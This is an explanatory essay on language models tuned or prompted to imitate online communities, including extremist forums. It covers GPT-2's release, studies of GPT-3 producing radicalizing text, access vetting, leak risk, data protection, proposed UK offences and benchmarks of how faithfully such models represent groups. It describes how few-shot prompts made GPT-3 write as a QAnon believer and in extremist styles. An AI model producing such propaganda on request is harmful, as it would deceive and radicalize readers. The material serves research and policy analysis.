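Jack Clark, who also co-wrote the OpenAI report, reconsidered the episode in an essay in his newsletter *Import AI*, linked in *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, June 2024). He wrote that all the misuses OpenAI had predicted did happen, but mostly much later, with far better systems, and with less serious effects than he had expected. He also thought OpenAI had run too few experiments. For instance, it had tested fake news on readers but had no comparable evidence for its warning about impersonation.

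By 2025 OpenAI was calling its treatment of GPT-2 "outsized caution". According to Fortune (2025), Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former policy lead, who co-wrote the 2019 report, accused the company of rewriting its history. The mild outcome of GPT-2's release counts against OpenAI's forecast more than against its decision to wait, because in February 2019 the company had little evidence either way.

### From tuned models to general ones

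CTEC's next study, *The Radicalization Risks of GPT-3 and Advanced Neural Language Models* (McGuffie and Newhouse, 2020), undermined the idea that the tuned model was what needed restricting. It tested GPT-3, the successor to GPT-2. OpenAI had not released GPT-3's weights, so McGuffie and Newhouse prompted the company's own copy through its programme for academics.

Tuning GPT-2 on manifestos took researchers 10 to 12 hours on a modest rented computer, chosen to match what a group without state backing could afford. A model tuned on white supremacist manifestos could not easily switch to Islamist text, and its answers sounded like a manifesto whatever the prompt. GPT-3 needed only a few sample posts in the prompt, and a user could switch ideologies by swapping the samples.

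McGuffie and Newhouse tested GPT-3 with questions about QAnon, an American conspiracy theory built around anonymous posts by a supposed government insider. Without any examples in the prompt, GPT-3 answered neutrally. Asked whether the insider was really a military intelligence official, it replied that there was no evidence for this. After they added three question-and-answer pairs written from a believer's viewpoint to the prompt, GPT-3 answered the same question with a yes.

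GPT-3 adopted the tone of a QAnon believer immediately but was inconsistent about the beliefs. In its neutral answers, it had reported a QAnon claim that John F. Kennedy Jr. faked his death; when answering as a believer, it said he had been murdered.

GPT-3 also imitated forum threads with several speakers. Given two real Russian posts and instructions in English, it wrote comments in understandable but less grammatical Russian. McGuffie and Newhouse took every printed example from their first or second attempt at a prompt, which limits cherry-picking. But they reported no success rates, and they judged the danger by comparing the text with features that earlier research links to radicalization, such as a strong group identity. Because no readers took part, the study provides very little evidence that the material would recruit anybody, though it is good evidence that GPT-3 could produce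 it.

McGuffie and Newhouse recommended a survey to find out whether people believe such text. Baele, Naserian and Katz carried one out for *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, using a model they had tuned on extremist writing. They recruited academics who had published research on the language of the Islamic State or of incels, an online subculture of men who resent women for their own lack of sexual relationships. According to a guide to the results from CREST, a British centre for research on security threats, the experts attributed fake Islamic State paragraphs to the group 87% of the time and genuine ones 86% of the time. In a second task, the experts knew that a model had written some of the texts, but they did only slightly better than guessing.

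The same guide gives a less alarming account of how those paragraphs were produced. The model generated a lot of "junk", and most of the rest needed small corrections from someone who knew the jargon before it was credible. The guide also says that convincing extremist prose still requires tuning, because each group has its own vocabulary and a general model soon makes mistakes. McGuffie and Newhouse had thought a few examples were enough. The two studies used different models and tests, so comparing them does not show how much tuning adds.

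If McGuffie and Newhouse were even roughly right, the 2019 plan of withholding specialised models has a large gap. It protects the tuned weights and the collected texts, but someone who can get the same effect from a prompt needs only a few posts, which any member of the forum can copy. The restrictions then have to apply to the general model. A company that runs the model on its own computers can choose its customers, filter the output and notice what people ask for.

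McGuffie and Newhouse called OpenAI's precautions strong. They worried most about copycat models without filters, and urged the makers and distributors of powerful models to restrict their use. A company loses those controls when someone runs the model on their own machine. GPT-J, the open-weight model Kilcher used to build GPT-4chan, was a small early example of what McGuffie and Newhouse feared.

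### Who gets through the vetting

OpenAI's four partners, all American universities or institutes, reached their agreements through what Solaiman and colleagues called "extensive negotiation". The standard contract forbade a partner to pass the model on, required a progress report every four weeks, and limited OpenAI's liability but not the partner's. Volunteer moderators and small charities usually lack the lawyers that universities have to handle such agreements.

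Some outsiders could not get answers even to technical questions. Aaron Gokaslan and Vanya Cohen, two master's students at Brown University, were trying to rebuild GPT-2. As Gokaslan, Cohen and colleagues recounted in *OpenGPT-2*, they made several unsuccessful attempts to contact its developers. (Solaiman and colleagues did later thank both students for comments on their report.)

Solaiman and colleagues acknowledged the problem of fairness and suggested vetting people once, then giving them access to several models on the same terms, as some genetics databases do. *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) proposes a neutral "staged release board" to choose who gets early access. Either approach would reduce paperwork, and a board would stop companies from choosing who examines their models. Both still need a test of who is qualified, and the easiest test is where a person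 works. Members of the community that a model imitates would rarely pass that test, though they may be the first to notice when the model misrepresents them.

### Rebuilding what somebody withholds

Gokaslan and Cohen had no experience of building language models, but they trained their own 1.5-billion-weight version using an estimated $50,000 of cloud computing that Google supplied. They released it in August 2019, before OpenAI released its own. OpenAI's delay depended on the model being hard to replicate, and they wanted partly to show that it wasn't. The dataset they made for the project was still being downloaded nearly 500,000 times a month in 2023, according to Brown University's *Four years later, AI language dataset created by Brown graduate students goes viral* (2023).

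Clark suspected that holding GPT-2 back had encouraged people to copy it to prove OpenAI wrong. He estimated that by 2024 training such a model cost about $250. Tuning an existing model was cheap even in 2019, and CTEC had named many of its source texts, so a competent imitator would not have needed CTEC's weights.

Defenders of restriction can answer that many people who could rebuild a model will not. Connor Leahy, a student in Munich, replicated GPT-2 and planned to publish the result, but changed his mind after talking to other researchers. The long gap between GPT-4chan and its successors also suggests that many who could rebuild a model choose not to.

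Delaying release also helps if somebody uses the time, for instance to train a detector on the withheld model's output. It is hard to make the delay long enough, though. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) estimates that substantial research on social effects takes several weeks to years. It also reports that Stability AI first offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service, and that the weights leaked 12 days later. Gathering and cleaning a community's posts is often more work than training the model, so withholding the prepared data may slow an imitator more than withholding the weights.

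### Checking work that few people can repeat

AI researchers check one another's claims partly by sharing models. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, which draws on 42 interviews with members of the field, found that attempts to change this custom met resistance and made slow progress. Those who resist have a point when a report publishes few results. CTEC, for example, printed only a few of its models' outputs, so readers can't work out how often the models changed sides or copied their sources.

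The developer's power over access may also affect what researchers publish. OpenAI's contract required partners to send the company any manuscript 30 days before submitting it to a publisher, and to get written approval, which the company could refuse only on safety grounds. A partner who hopes to test the next model also has a reason to soften criticism of the current one. The neutral board proposed in 2021 would reduce this pressure, because auditors who reported unflattering output would no longer depend on the developer's goodwill for access.

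Restricted access can still let more than one team see the model. A second vetted team could rerun the tests on the same weights and publish its own counts, which would answer much of the objection without making the model public. OpenAI's partners came close to this on one question, since the University of Texas was also studying whether tuning makes GPT-2's text harder to detect.

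## The case against building them at all

Restricted access still leaves a model on somebody's server, in the care of people who change jobs and lose laptops. On a stricter view, nobody should build a community model in the first place. The argument has four premises:

1. Nobody can recall weights once they leak.
2. Detecting propaganda takes classifiers, which label text, and not generators, which write it.
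3. The people imitated never agreed to it.
4. A model that speaks for a group can displace the group's members.

The best-known critics of GPT-4chan held only parts of this view. They objected more to how Kilcher used or released the model than to his decision to train it.

### Leaks

Leaked weights are hard to take back. Hugging Face blocked GPT-4chan within days, but copies already existed elsewhere. A LoRA adapter is small enough to copy onto a phone.

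The risk grows with the number of people who hold the model and the time they keep it. If each holder has a probability *p* of leaking it in any year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak among *n* holders over *t* years is

1 − (1 − p)^(nt)

If each laboratory had a 1% chance of leaking the model each year (an invented figure for *p*), twenty vetted laboratories that kept it for five years would have a 63% chance of at least one leak. A single laboratory that trained the model, tested it for a month and deleted it would have a chance below 0.1%. The risk of a leak is therefore a stronger argument against sharing and keeping a model than against building one. The laboratory would lose little by deleting the model, because it could cheaply train it again, although it would then have to guard the training posts instead.

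How much a leak matters also depends on the group. A prompted chatbot can already imitate a famous forum, so leaking a model of one adds little. A leak matters more when the group is closed and only the researcher holds its posts.

### Classifiers and generators

A classifier takes in a post and returns a label or a probability. Someone who stole it couldn't use it to write propaganda, though they could run their own drafts through it until one passed. For a moderator's daily work, a classifier is enough.

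The case against building these models is less convincing when it comes to building and testing classifiers. Jonathan Hall, then Britain's Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, explained in *The Terrorism Acts in 2023* (2025) that platforms catch much terrorist material by matching it against known files, and that generative AI could defeat this by producing new material. To test whether a detector can catch new material, somebody has to make some, as CTEC did to test Grover.

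A test team therefore needs a generator temporarily, and the moderators may never need one. The premise also covers only detection, and a label doesn't help a pollster who wants to know how a group would answer a question.

### Consent and data protection

The objection about consent is weak for some texts and strong for others. CTEC used manifestos that attackers had written for the widest possible audience, and requiring the attackers' permission would give violent movements a veto over who studies them. Scholars quote and analyse public speech without asking. But Chu and colleagues trained a model on the tweets of people who promoted eating disorders. Many of these people were presumably ill, and it is hard to believe they expected a program to write new tweets in their style.

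European law partly supports the objection. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), political opinions and religious or philosophical beliefs are "special categories" of personal data, as are ethnic origin, health and sex life. Article 9 bans processing them unless an exception applies. Processing includes collecting and storing, so a builder needs an exception before downloading any such data, as well as the legal basis required for any use of personal data. Britain kept almost the same rules when it left the EU.

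Explicit consent is one exception, but hardly anyone could obtain it from ten thousand forum users. Another exception covers data that people have "manifestly made public" about themselves. A party activist's tweet from an open account should qualify. A post in a forum that admits only approved members may not. In a 2023 case about Meta, the EU's Court of Justice looked for a deliberate choice to make the data accessible to an unlimited number of people. The exception also doesn't cover a user's claim that his neighbour has joined a far-right party, because the neighbour didn't make that information public.

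Researchers have their own exception. It needs a basis in EU or national law and requires safeguards, such as collecting no more data than the study needs and replacing names with codes where possible. The GDPR also relaxes some duties, including the duty to erase a person's data on request, where compliance would seriously impair the research. The exception depends on the purpose, so it can cover a political scientist who tunes a model on libertarians' posts but not a campaign that collects the same posts to choose a slogan. In an opinion adopted in December 2024, Europe's data-protection authorities said that whether a trained model's weights are personal data depends largely on how likely it is that somebody could extract people's data from them. A model that repeats its training posts therefore has a legal problem too.

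Pseudonyms complicate this because the GDPR protects only people who could be identified. A hypothetical user called fuelrebel62 may be unidentifiable until he mentions his village, his job and his bad knee. The legal test is whether anyone is reasonably likely to have the means to identify him. In September 2025 the Court of Justice held that the same coded data can be personal for one holder but not for another. A forum's owner, who has users' email addresses, may therefore have duties that a scholar with only the text does not, unless the scholar could identify fuelrebel62 with a search engine.

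The exceptions are a poor fit for people who post under pseudonyms. They have published their opinions but hidden that the opinions are theirs, so it is debatable what they have "made public". Replacing their usernames with codes protects them very little, since the usernames were already pseudonyms and the clues to their identities are in the posts. Even offering to remove posts on request is awkward, because a scholar who asked people to prove which account was theirs would be compiling a list that links names to accounts, which the pseudonyms were meant to prevent.

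If someone withdraws consent, the builder of a small community model can delete that person's posts and retrain it in minutes, while no company will retrain the large base model for one person. But retraining doesn't change copies of the weights that other people have already downloaded. Consent, like the risk of leaks, is therefore a better reason to restrict access to a model than to leave it unbuilt.

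### Speaking in place of the members

If a transport ministry asks a model of anti-tax libertarians about a new fuel duty and stops inviting their association to hearings, its members lose the chance to bargain, object to the question or change their minds. The model may also give a single answer where the members disagree.

The ministry is responsible for this, though, and it could have done the same with a prompted chatbot, which a ban on tuning would not cover. Displacement is a good reason to forbid public bodies and pollsters from using models in certain ways, but it is the weakest of the four premises for not building one.

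### Hall's proposed offence

None of these premises depends on the law forbidding the model itself. Hall considered whether it should.

He took seriously the case for doing nothing. Terrorists also exploit vans, and most people who build AI models are out of reach of the British police. Fear of a terrorism conviction could drive programmers abroad. The only case he knew of in which a chatbot appeared to have discussed planning an attack with its user was that of Jaswant Singh Chail, whose chatbot was a virtual girlfriend. He knew of no chatbot designed to radicalise people. He weighed these points against Parliament's slow response to the internet, which had changed terrorism many years before the Online Safety Act 2023.

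Hall then looked for gaps in the law. A person who publishes AI-written text encouraging terrorism is liable much as if he had written it himself. The person who trained the model usually is not, because he has published nothing and the law treats preparing to encourage terrorism differently from preparing an attack. He is liable under the general law on assisting crime only if prosecutors can prove that he had a close link to the eventual user and intended to assist particular offences. If a chatbot tries to radicalise a user in a private conversation, there may be no offence of encouragement, because a machine cannot commit one and no human has addressed another. However, possessing a model that somebody has specially adapted to give information for planning attacks can already be a crime.

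To fill the gap, Hall turned to the law on hacking tools. Under the Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person can commit an offence by making or adapting a program intended for hacking, even if he never passes it on. Hall first considered applying the same rule to anyone who makes a model intending it to produce encouragement of terrorism. He found this too broad because it would cover a satirist and could also cover the maker of any popular chatbot. English law can treat someone as intending a result he knows to be virtually certain, and among millions of users, somebody is virtually certain to ask for terrorist content.

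Limiting the offence to programs *designed* for such content would spare both, but the offence would then be very hard to prove. Most terrorist propaganda glorifies or complains without encouraging an attack, so a prosecutor would have to show that the maker had aimed at the narrow illegal part. Hall therefore preferred an offence of making a program designed to stir up hatred on grounds of race, religion or sexuality. He thought this would cover most terrorist propaganda without giving the terrorist label to people who do not need the special supervision that comes with it. His formal recommendation, however, asks the government to consider legislating against the "creation or possession" of such programs, and mentions only racial and religious hatred.

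In December, the Home Secretary, Shabana Mahmood, agreed to include the recommendation in her department's work on wider AI legislation (Mahmood, 2025, *Response to the 2023 annual report*). *The Terrorism Acts in 2024* (Hall, 2026) lists it as accepted. That is fair, since Hall had asked ministers only to consider a law, but it doesn't commit them to passing one. Two weeks later, the King's Speech, which sets out the government's plans for the parliamentary session, contained no separate AI bill (Jones, 2026, *King's Speech signals diffuse UK digital policy agenda, but no AI bill*).

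Parliament created other offences for AI tools in the Crime and Policing Act, which became law on April 29, 2026. Osborne Clarke's *Online Safety* (2026) lists offences covering tools that generate intimate images or child sexual abuse material, but none covering tools that generate hatred. The Act also lets ministers amend online safety law by regulation to reduce the risks of illegal AI-generated content. While the Act was still a bill, Hall, the Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation, warned in his note *Round 2* (2026) that this power was wide enough in principle to create new offences, and suggested that Parliament rule that out.

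Law firms have given conflicting accounts of a further offence. In March the House of Lords voted to criminalise developing or supplying chatbots that produce certain content, including content that promotes terrorism or violence. In June, RPC's *Legislative proposal to criminalise unsafe AI chatbots* (2026) described this as a proposal that the Commons had yet to consider, but that was out of date because the Act had already passed. Clyde & Co's *The Crime and Policing Act 2026* states that the Act does create an offence of this kind. Anyone in Britain who plans to supply a model of an extremist group should check the Act itself.

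### What a researcher would need from such a law

A scholar's model of an antisemitic forum and a propagandist's would both write antisemitic posts on request. Whether Hall's offence would treat their makers differently depends on what "designed" means. Both makers would be guilty if it refers to what the program is built to produce. If it refers to the maker's purpose, the scholar would be innocent, but prosecutors would have to work out that purpose from emails and funding applications.

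Criminalising possession would extend liability to people who trained nothing, such as a second team rerunning the tests. The hacking-tools offence also covers anyone who supplies a tool believing that others are likely to use it for crime. If a hatred offence had the same rule, a scholar who posted weights for anyone to download after colleagues had warned of misuse would face much greater legal risk than one who shared them with a single laboratory.

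British law offers two patterns for a defence. The first comes from a new offence that makes adapting, possessing or supplying a child-abuse image generator punishable by up to five years in prison. According to the government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the communications regulator Ofcom and the intelligence agencies have defences, and ministers may permit other organisations to hold generators for purposes such as testing. An approved laboratory then knows it is acting legally, but a doctoral student or a small charity may never be approved. The second comes from the Terrorism Act 2000, which makes it a crime to possess information useful to a terrorist but allows a "reasonable excuse" and names academic research and journalism as examples. Once the accused produces some evidence of an excuse, the prosecution must disprove it. That protects people whom no minister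 has approved, but they may be arrested before they learn whether their excuse is accepted.

The second pattern seems better for text models, because the researchers are more scattered and the material is often lawful to read, unlike images of child abuse. The defence would have to cover both holding a model and lending it to a colleague, and it should not protect a researcher who posts the output to unsuspecting readers, as Kilcher did.

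### A charity and a misogynist forum

Imagine a British charity that counsels young men drifting towards a forum where users celebrate violence against women. Its new counsellors freeze when a client talks like the forum's users, so the charity wants to tune a model on the forum's posts for them to practise with.

Hall's offence would probably not apply, because it covers race, religion and sexuality but not sex, even though "Incel" is a category of concern in the statistics of Prevent, the government's programme against radicalisation. If some posts include advice on attacks, the model might count as information useful to a terrorist, so the charity would have to remove those posts before training. It should also watch the planned National Security Bill, which would criminalise creating and sharing harmful violent material online, according to DLA Piper (2026).

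Data protection is the bigger obstacle. The posts discuss sex, loneliness and suicidal thoughts, so many of them are special-category data, and some of the users will be children. Training staff is not scientific research, so the charity could not rely on the legal provisions for research. Britain's Data Protection Act 2018 can allow such data to be used for confidential counselling or for safeguarding people at risk, but the charity would have to show that copying a forum was necessary for one of those purposes.

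The premise about classifiers doesn't apply here, because a counsellor needs something to talk to and a classifier only outputs labels. But the forum may be the wrong thing to imitate, since its users write to impress one another. A frightened seventeen-year-old alone with a counsellor is likely to speak differently, and the ones who ask for help may be those who post least. A tuned model would prepare staff for the vocabulary and the hostility, but it might mislead them about the client.

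The charity should therefore start with former members willing to play the part, and with an ordinary chatbot prompted to play a character they helped write. Neither requires copying the forum. If counsellors still freeze, the charity could ask a university to tune a model on a filtered set of posts and run it on the university's own server, with a trainer in the room and a set date for deleting the model. The charity would never hold the weights, and the university could compare counsellors who practised on the model with those who practised on the chatbot before anyone decided whether to keep the model.

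## How faithfully the models represent a community

A model can sound like a community without representing it accurately. The charity's counsellors could practise on a model that sounds exactly like the forum and still be unprepared for their clients. Scholars and pollsters need fidelity, a close match between the model's answers and what members say or believe. A propagandist who posts under fifty invented names can often make do with plausibility, since readers only have to take him for a member. Plausible but unfaithful models would therefore help propagandists more than researchers, and there would be less reason to build them. Supporters of release have a stronger case if the models are faithful, because they can then weigh the benefit to research against the risk of misuse.

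In *AI Extremism*, Baele and Brace (2024) expect groups whose standing depends on religious authority, such as the Islamic State, to keep human writers for doctrine and use models for less important work like the posts of unofficial supporters.

A model can match a group's average opinion, the spread of opinion among its members, or its style, and succeed at one while failing at another. If half of a forum's members would rate the fuel duty 0 out of 100 and the other half 40, a model that always answers 20 matches the average but misses the spread, and gives an answer no member would give. A model that copies the forum's swearing but praises the duty matches its style but not its opinion.

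### CommunityLM's thirty questions

The early benchmark for community models tests average opinion. In *CommunityLM*, Jiang, Beeferman and colleagues (2022) sorted American Twitter users by the politicians they followed. They counted users as Democrats if they followed at least six Democratic politicians and no Republican ones, and as Republicans if they followed at least two Republican politicians and no Democratic ones. The researchers tuned one copy of the smallest GPT-2 on 4.7 million tweets from the Democrats and another on 4.7 million from the Republicans. They used no tweets posted after April 10, 2020, the day a national survey began asking 3,080 adults to rate 16 public figures and 14 groups from 0 to 100.

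Each model completed a phrase such as "Joe Biden is the" 1,000 times. A separate program labelled every answer negative (−1), neutral (0) or positive (1), and the average became that party's stance. A prediction was correct if the party with the warmer model also gave the warmer rating in the survey:

sign(m_R − m_D) = sign(s_R − s_D)

Here m is a model's average sentiment, s is the average survey rating, and R and D stand for Republicans and Democrats. Democrats gave the higher rating to 21 of the 30 people and groups, so always answering "Democrats" would score 70%. The table shows the best result for each method.

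| Method | Score | Items right out of 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Always "Democrats" | 70.0% | 21 |
| Untuned GPT-2, told which party to speak for | 77.3% | 23.2 |
| Search for tweets with the full name | 86.7% | 26 |
| GPT-2 trained on the tweets alone | 90.7% | 27.2 |
| Search for tweets with the surname | 93.3% | 28 |
| GPT-3, told which party to speak for | 93.3% | 28 |
| GPT-2 tuned on the tweets | 97.3% | 29.2 |

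The GPT-2 scores include fractions of an item because they are averages of five runs. The two searches collected real tweets that mentioned a name and averaged their sentiment, without using a language model to generate any text.

The tuned GPT-2 got six more items right than the same small model untuned, a large improvement, but only about one more than GPT-3 or the surname search. The tuned model and the search gave different answers on three items. The model was right about "illegal immigrants" and "big business", and the search was right about "White people". A different list of thirty names could easily have put the search ahead.

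The choice of wording mattered more than the choice between these methods. Jiang and colleagues tried four phrasings, and the tuned model's score ranged from 84.7% to 97.3%. GPT-3 scored 93.3% with one phrasing and 83.3% with each of the others. Jiang and colleagues could use survey results to see which phrasing worked best, but a scholar studying a forum that nobody has surveyed would have to guess.

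The test is also lenient because it checks only which party is warmer, not by how much. After the prompt "Dr. Fauci is a", the Republican model's most likely next words were "liar" and "joke", while the Democratic model's was "hero". In the survey, the two parties' ratings of Anthony Fauci, the government's best-known infectious-disease expert, were only 8.4 points apart. Word probabilities and survey ratings are on different scales, so this doesn't prove that the models exaggerated the disagreement, but the item would have counted as correct even if they had.

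Some errors come from the posts rather than the model. Both models rated Andrew Yang, a candidate for the Democratic nomination, very highly. So did the keyword search, which ranked him first among Democrats and third among Republicans. Jiang and colleagues attribute this to who uses Twitter. A model can represent its training posts perfectly and still misrepresent a party, because most of the party's voters never tweet about politics.

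### Twenty communities instead of two

In *Reading Between the Tweets*, He, Rao and colleagues (2024) set a harder task with the same survey questions. They grouped Twitter users by the news outlets they shared and tuned a separate GPT-2 for each of the 20 largest communities. They then compared rankings with a correlation that is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relation.

The models' rankings of the 20 communities by warmth towards a given person or group had a correlation of about 0.45 with the expected rankings. This rose to 0.50 when the researchers also trained each model on tweets from communities that its community's members retweeted. The correlation was only 0.16 when each model ranked the 30 people and groups by how much its own community liked them, a task closer to what a scholar of a single movement wants to know.

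Even that figure covers only the ten largest communities. He and colleagues left out the others, which had fewer than half a million tweets each, because every method they tried gave negative correlations for them. A newer base model might need less data, but the result is discouraging for anyone with a few thousand posts from a small forum.

Nobody had surveyed these communities, so the researchers calculated the expected ratings from the national survey:

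expected rating = (liberal share × liberals' average) + (conservative share × conservatives' average)

The shares are the proportions of liberal and conservative tweets in the community, so the expected order of the communities on any question depends only on how liberal each one is. One community's most-shared outlet was Reason, a libertarian magazine, and 48% of its tweets were liberal. The formula treats its members as an almost even mixture of ordinary liberals and conservatives. If the model had learned distinctively libertarian opinions, they would have counted as errors. The low correlations therefore reflect faults in the expected order as well as in the models.

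Prompted GPT-3 scored near zero or below on both tasks. This result is weak evidence about prompting today, because the researchers used a small version of GPT-3 and asked it to speak as an independent who agreed with each party a stated percentage of the time.

### Tweets that come back word for word

Jiang and colleagues checked whether the tuned models' answers to the "is the" and "are the" prompts also appeared in the training tweets. 65% of the Republican model's answers did, and 70% of the Democratic model's.

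This helps explain why the surname search did so well. A model that mostly repeats tweets about a politician comes close to retrieving them, so averaging its output is an indirect way of averaging the tweets. But the model can connect different names for the same person, whereas the full-name search missed every tweet that said only "Biden".

The privacy risk depends on what the models repeated. Some matches may be stock phrases that thousands of people have tweeted, which would expose nobody. But a reader can use a search engine to find out who wrote a distinctive sentence, and the sentences in this test express political opinions, which have special protection under European law. The models' weights may also retain tweets that their authors have deleted. A scholar who prints an example of "synthetic" text may be quoting a real person without permission.

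Copying also weakens one compromise between open and restricted release, which is to publish the weights but withhold the posts. Withholding the posts achieves little if anyone can recover them by prompting the model.

Builders can reduce the problem. Jiang and colleagues trained for ten passes through the data and advise using fewer to limit repetition. They also advise against greedy decoding, which always picks the most likely next word, but they report using it in one part of their paper and sampling words at random in another. Only sampling could have produced their 1,000 varied answers, so they must already have avoided greedy decoding, and training for fewer passes looks like the more useful advice. Builders should also search the output for copies before releasing anything, as Chu and colleagues did when they removed near-copies from their models' tweets about dieting.

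### Hostility towards "them"

Hu, Kyrychenko and colleagues (2023) later used the same tweets to test how partisans talk about insiders and outsiders. In *Generative language models exhibit social identity biases*, they had language models complete sentences beginning "We are" and "They are", then used a program to label the results positive, neutral or negative. They tested twelve small models before and after tuning them on the partisan tweets.

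After tuning, the odds of a negative sentence were 6.5 times as high for "They are" as for "We are", up from 1.8 times before tuning. Positive sentences became rarer for both, but less so for "We are", so the odds of a positive sentence were 4.6 times as high for "We are" as for "They are", up from 1.9 times.

Hu and colleagues describe the out-group sentences as almost seven times more likely to be negative, but this figure is a ratio of odds, which overstates the difference if read as a ratio of probabilities. If 10% of the "We are" sentences are negative, the odds are 1 to 9. Multiplying those odds by 6.5 means that 42% of the "They are" sentences are negative, about four times the percentage for "We are".

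It is unclear whether the partisans were this hostile or the models exaggerated their hostility. The study's human baseline came from general web text, in which the odds of a "They are" sentence being negative were 69% higher. The comparison shows that the tuned models were more hostile than the web text, but not whether they were more hostile than the tweets. Testing that would require applying the same measure to the "We are" and "They are" sentences in the tweets.

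One experiment in the study shows that the hostility came from the training data. When the researchers deleted all positive sentences about the in-group and all negative sentences about the out-group from that data, the tuned GPT-2 was about as even-handed as the untuned version, or more so.

Another result hints that the models exaggerate the hostility in their data. If a model reproduced the proportions in its data, deleting half of the hostile sentences should roughly halve its odds of producing one. When Hu and colleagues did this, the bias fell only slightly. However, they identified hostile sentences with word lists, which probably missed some, and hostile tweets without words such as "they" stayed in the data.

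Even a model that matched the tweets exactly could exaggerate the hostility of the party's voters. Users counted as partisans in this data only if they followed politicians from one side and none from the other, and people who do that may dislike their opponents more than the average voter does. People who tweet often also supply more of the data. A scholar can use such a model to study how committed partisans talk on Twitter, but it would be a mistake to use it to predict how Republicans would treat a Democratic neighbour.

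### Right tone, wrong opinion

Tuning seems to capture how partisans sound more reliably than what they think. In *Inducing Political Bias Allows Language Models Anticipate Partisan Reactions to Controversies*, He, Guo and colleagues (2023) tuned Llama 2 on the CommunityLM tweets so that one model could write as either side. They generated 1,000 tweets per issue and compared them with real tweets about Covid-19 and abortion and with tweets by members of Congress. They looked at emotion, moral language (such as appeals to fairness or loyalty) and stance.

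The tuned model's emotional and moral tone was closer to the real tweets than the untuned model's in 42 of 44 comparisons. Two of these comparisons rest on a row of figures that also appears among the stance results, probably by mistake. The tuned model's stance was closer in only 15 of 32 comparisons. It was closer in nine of ten on Covid but only two of ten on abortion.

Timing may be part of the reason. The training tweets stopped in April 2020, and the abortion tweets date from 2022, the year the Supreme Court ended the constitutional right to abortion. But timing cannot be the whole reason, because the model also improved on Covid vaccines, which did not exist when the training data ended.

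Prompting worked less well for tone. In *Whose Emotions and Moral Sentiments Do Language Models Reflect?*, He, Guo and colleagues (2024) asked 36 models to write tweets about Covid and abortion. The emotional tone of nearly all the models was further from both liberals and conservatives than the two groups were from each other. Telling a model which side to write for brought most of the chat models closer to that side on Covid, but a gap remained. All 36 models are now old, and newer ones may be better at matching tone.

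If tuning improves a model's tone more than its stance, the case for using it in research is weaker. The right tone directly helps a forum troll but does very little for a pollster. Scholars of rhetoric are an exception because they study tone.

### Fooling readers and fooling experts

Pazzaglia and colleagues tested the plausibility of replies from the Llama 2 model they had tuned on Reddit arguments. They compared the untuned and tuned models, each with and without a prompt that gave the post's title and subreddit and asked for an engaging, natural reply. Each of the four versions answered 48 comments. Sixteen people then rated the replies to ten of those comments without knowing which ones a human had written.

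Raters scored how human the replies seemed on a five-point scale, giving 3.87 to the model that was both tuned and prompted and 3.71 to the real replies. With 16 raters and ten comments, that difference is too small to rank one above the other. Prompting alone produced the most provocative replies, at 4.03 out of 5, so someone who only wants to start arguments may not need to tune a model.

The study provides almost no evidence of how faithfully a model can represent a particular community. The researchers pooled 16 subreddits, including ones for Trump supporters, flat-earthers and sceptics, so the model learned to argue like a Reddit user in general. They also don't report that the raters belonged to any of the subreddits. The paper gives two incompatible sets of training settings, which would make the work hard to repeat. Raters also have an easier task in a survey than they would on a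 live forum, where readers have no reason to look for a machine. This was the case for users of /pol/ and of the Reddit forum in a secret University of Zurich experiment.

In *Is AI-Generated Extremism Credible?*, even specialists attributed fake Islamic State paragraphs to the group about as often as real ones.

The judges were deciding only whether a text came from the group and did not know that a machine had written some of the texts. Their answers are good evidence that the model could imitate the group's style. When they knew that some texts were synthetic, they performed close to chance and had little confidence in their answers.

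Baele and Brace report that the researchers deliberately limited the time and resources they used to tune GPT-3. The study doesn't establish that the tuning was necessary, because it didn't compare the tuned model with a prompted one.

Human editing also contributed to the result. According to CREST's *Artificial Intelligence and Extremism*, the model was good at insults and short anecdotes, but longer texts needed more correction. The experts were therefore judging text that a model had written and a person had edited. This is realistic for a propaganda team, but it is a poor test of what the model had learned. No one checked whether the group would endorse the fake paragraphs.

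PsyPost's *Voters find AI-generated debate answers more authentic than real political speech* describes an experiment in which participants favoured machine-written answers over public figures' real ones. A high authenticity rating therefore doesn't prove that a model is faithful, and a scholar who validates a community model by asking whether its posts sound right may be selecting for stereotypes.

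### Disagreement inside a group

*Large language models that replace human participants can harmfully misportray and flatten identity groups* (Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson, 2024) compares four prompted models with 3,200 people across 16 identities, such as Black women, millennials and people with impaired vision. Some participants answered questions as themselves, and others answered as they imagined a member of another group would.

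The models' answers often resembled outsiders' imitations of a group more than the members' own answers. On a question about life with a particular identity, the models were closer to the imitations in 23 of 24 comparisons for White people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. When asked to answer a question about immigration as a person with impaired vision, GPT-4 mentioned being unable to see pictures of the border properly.

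Wang and colleagues blame the training text. Web pages rarely record who wrote them, so a phrase such as "blind person" often comes from somebody writing about blind people rather than from a blind person. Tuning on members' own posts addresses that cause, which is one of the better arguments for tuning over prompting. The paper makes no claim about models trained on text linked to the identities of the people who wrote it.

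Wang and colleagues also found that the models flattened groups, giving a narrower range of answers than the members did. They attribute this to the training loss, because it rewards the model for producing the likelier text. That explanation is incomplete. Suppose 60% of a forum's members call the fuel duty "theft" and 40% call it "unwise". A model that gives "theft" a probability p has an average loss of

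−0.6 log p − 0.4 log(1 − p)

Suppose 60% of a community's members would answer yes to a question and 40% would answer no, and a model trained on their answers says yes with probability p. The model's expected cross-entropy loss is −0.6 ln p − 0.4 ln(1 − p), which is lowest at p = 0.6, where it equals 0.67. At p = 0.9 it is 0.98. Training therefore penalises a model that gives the minority view too little weight.

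Flattening can enter later, when the model chooses its words. A setting called temperature, T, changes the probability of "theft" to

p^(1/T) ÷ [p^(1/T) + (1 − p)^(1/T)]

If a community splits 60/40 between two views and a model has learned that split, the model gives the majority view 60% of the time at a sampling temperature of T = 1. That share rises to 69% at T = 0.5 and approaches 100% as T approaches zero, so the minority view disappears. Wang and colleagues found that raising the temperature reduced flattening but did not remove it.

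Training a model to be a helpful chatbot is another likely cause, and all four of their models had this training. Hu and colleagues saw something similar when they asked chat models to complete "We are". They got many near-identical sentences about being ready for any challenge, and raising the temperature did not make the sentences more varied. A builder who wants to capture a community's range of opinion should probably tune a model without chat training, sample its answers at T = 1 and report how they vary.

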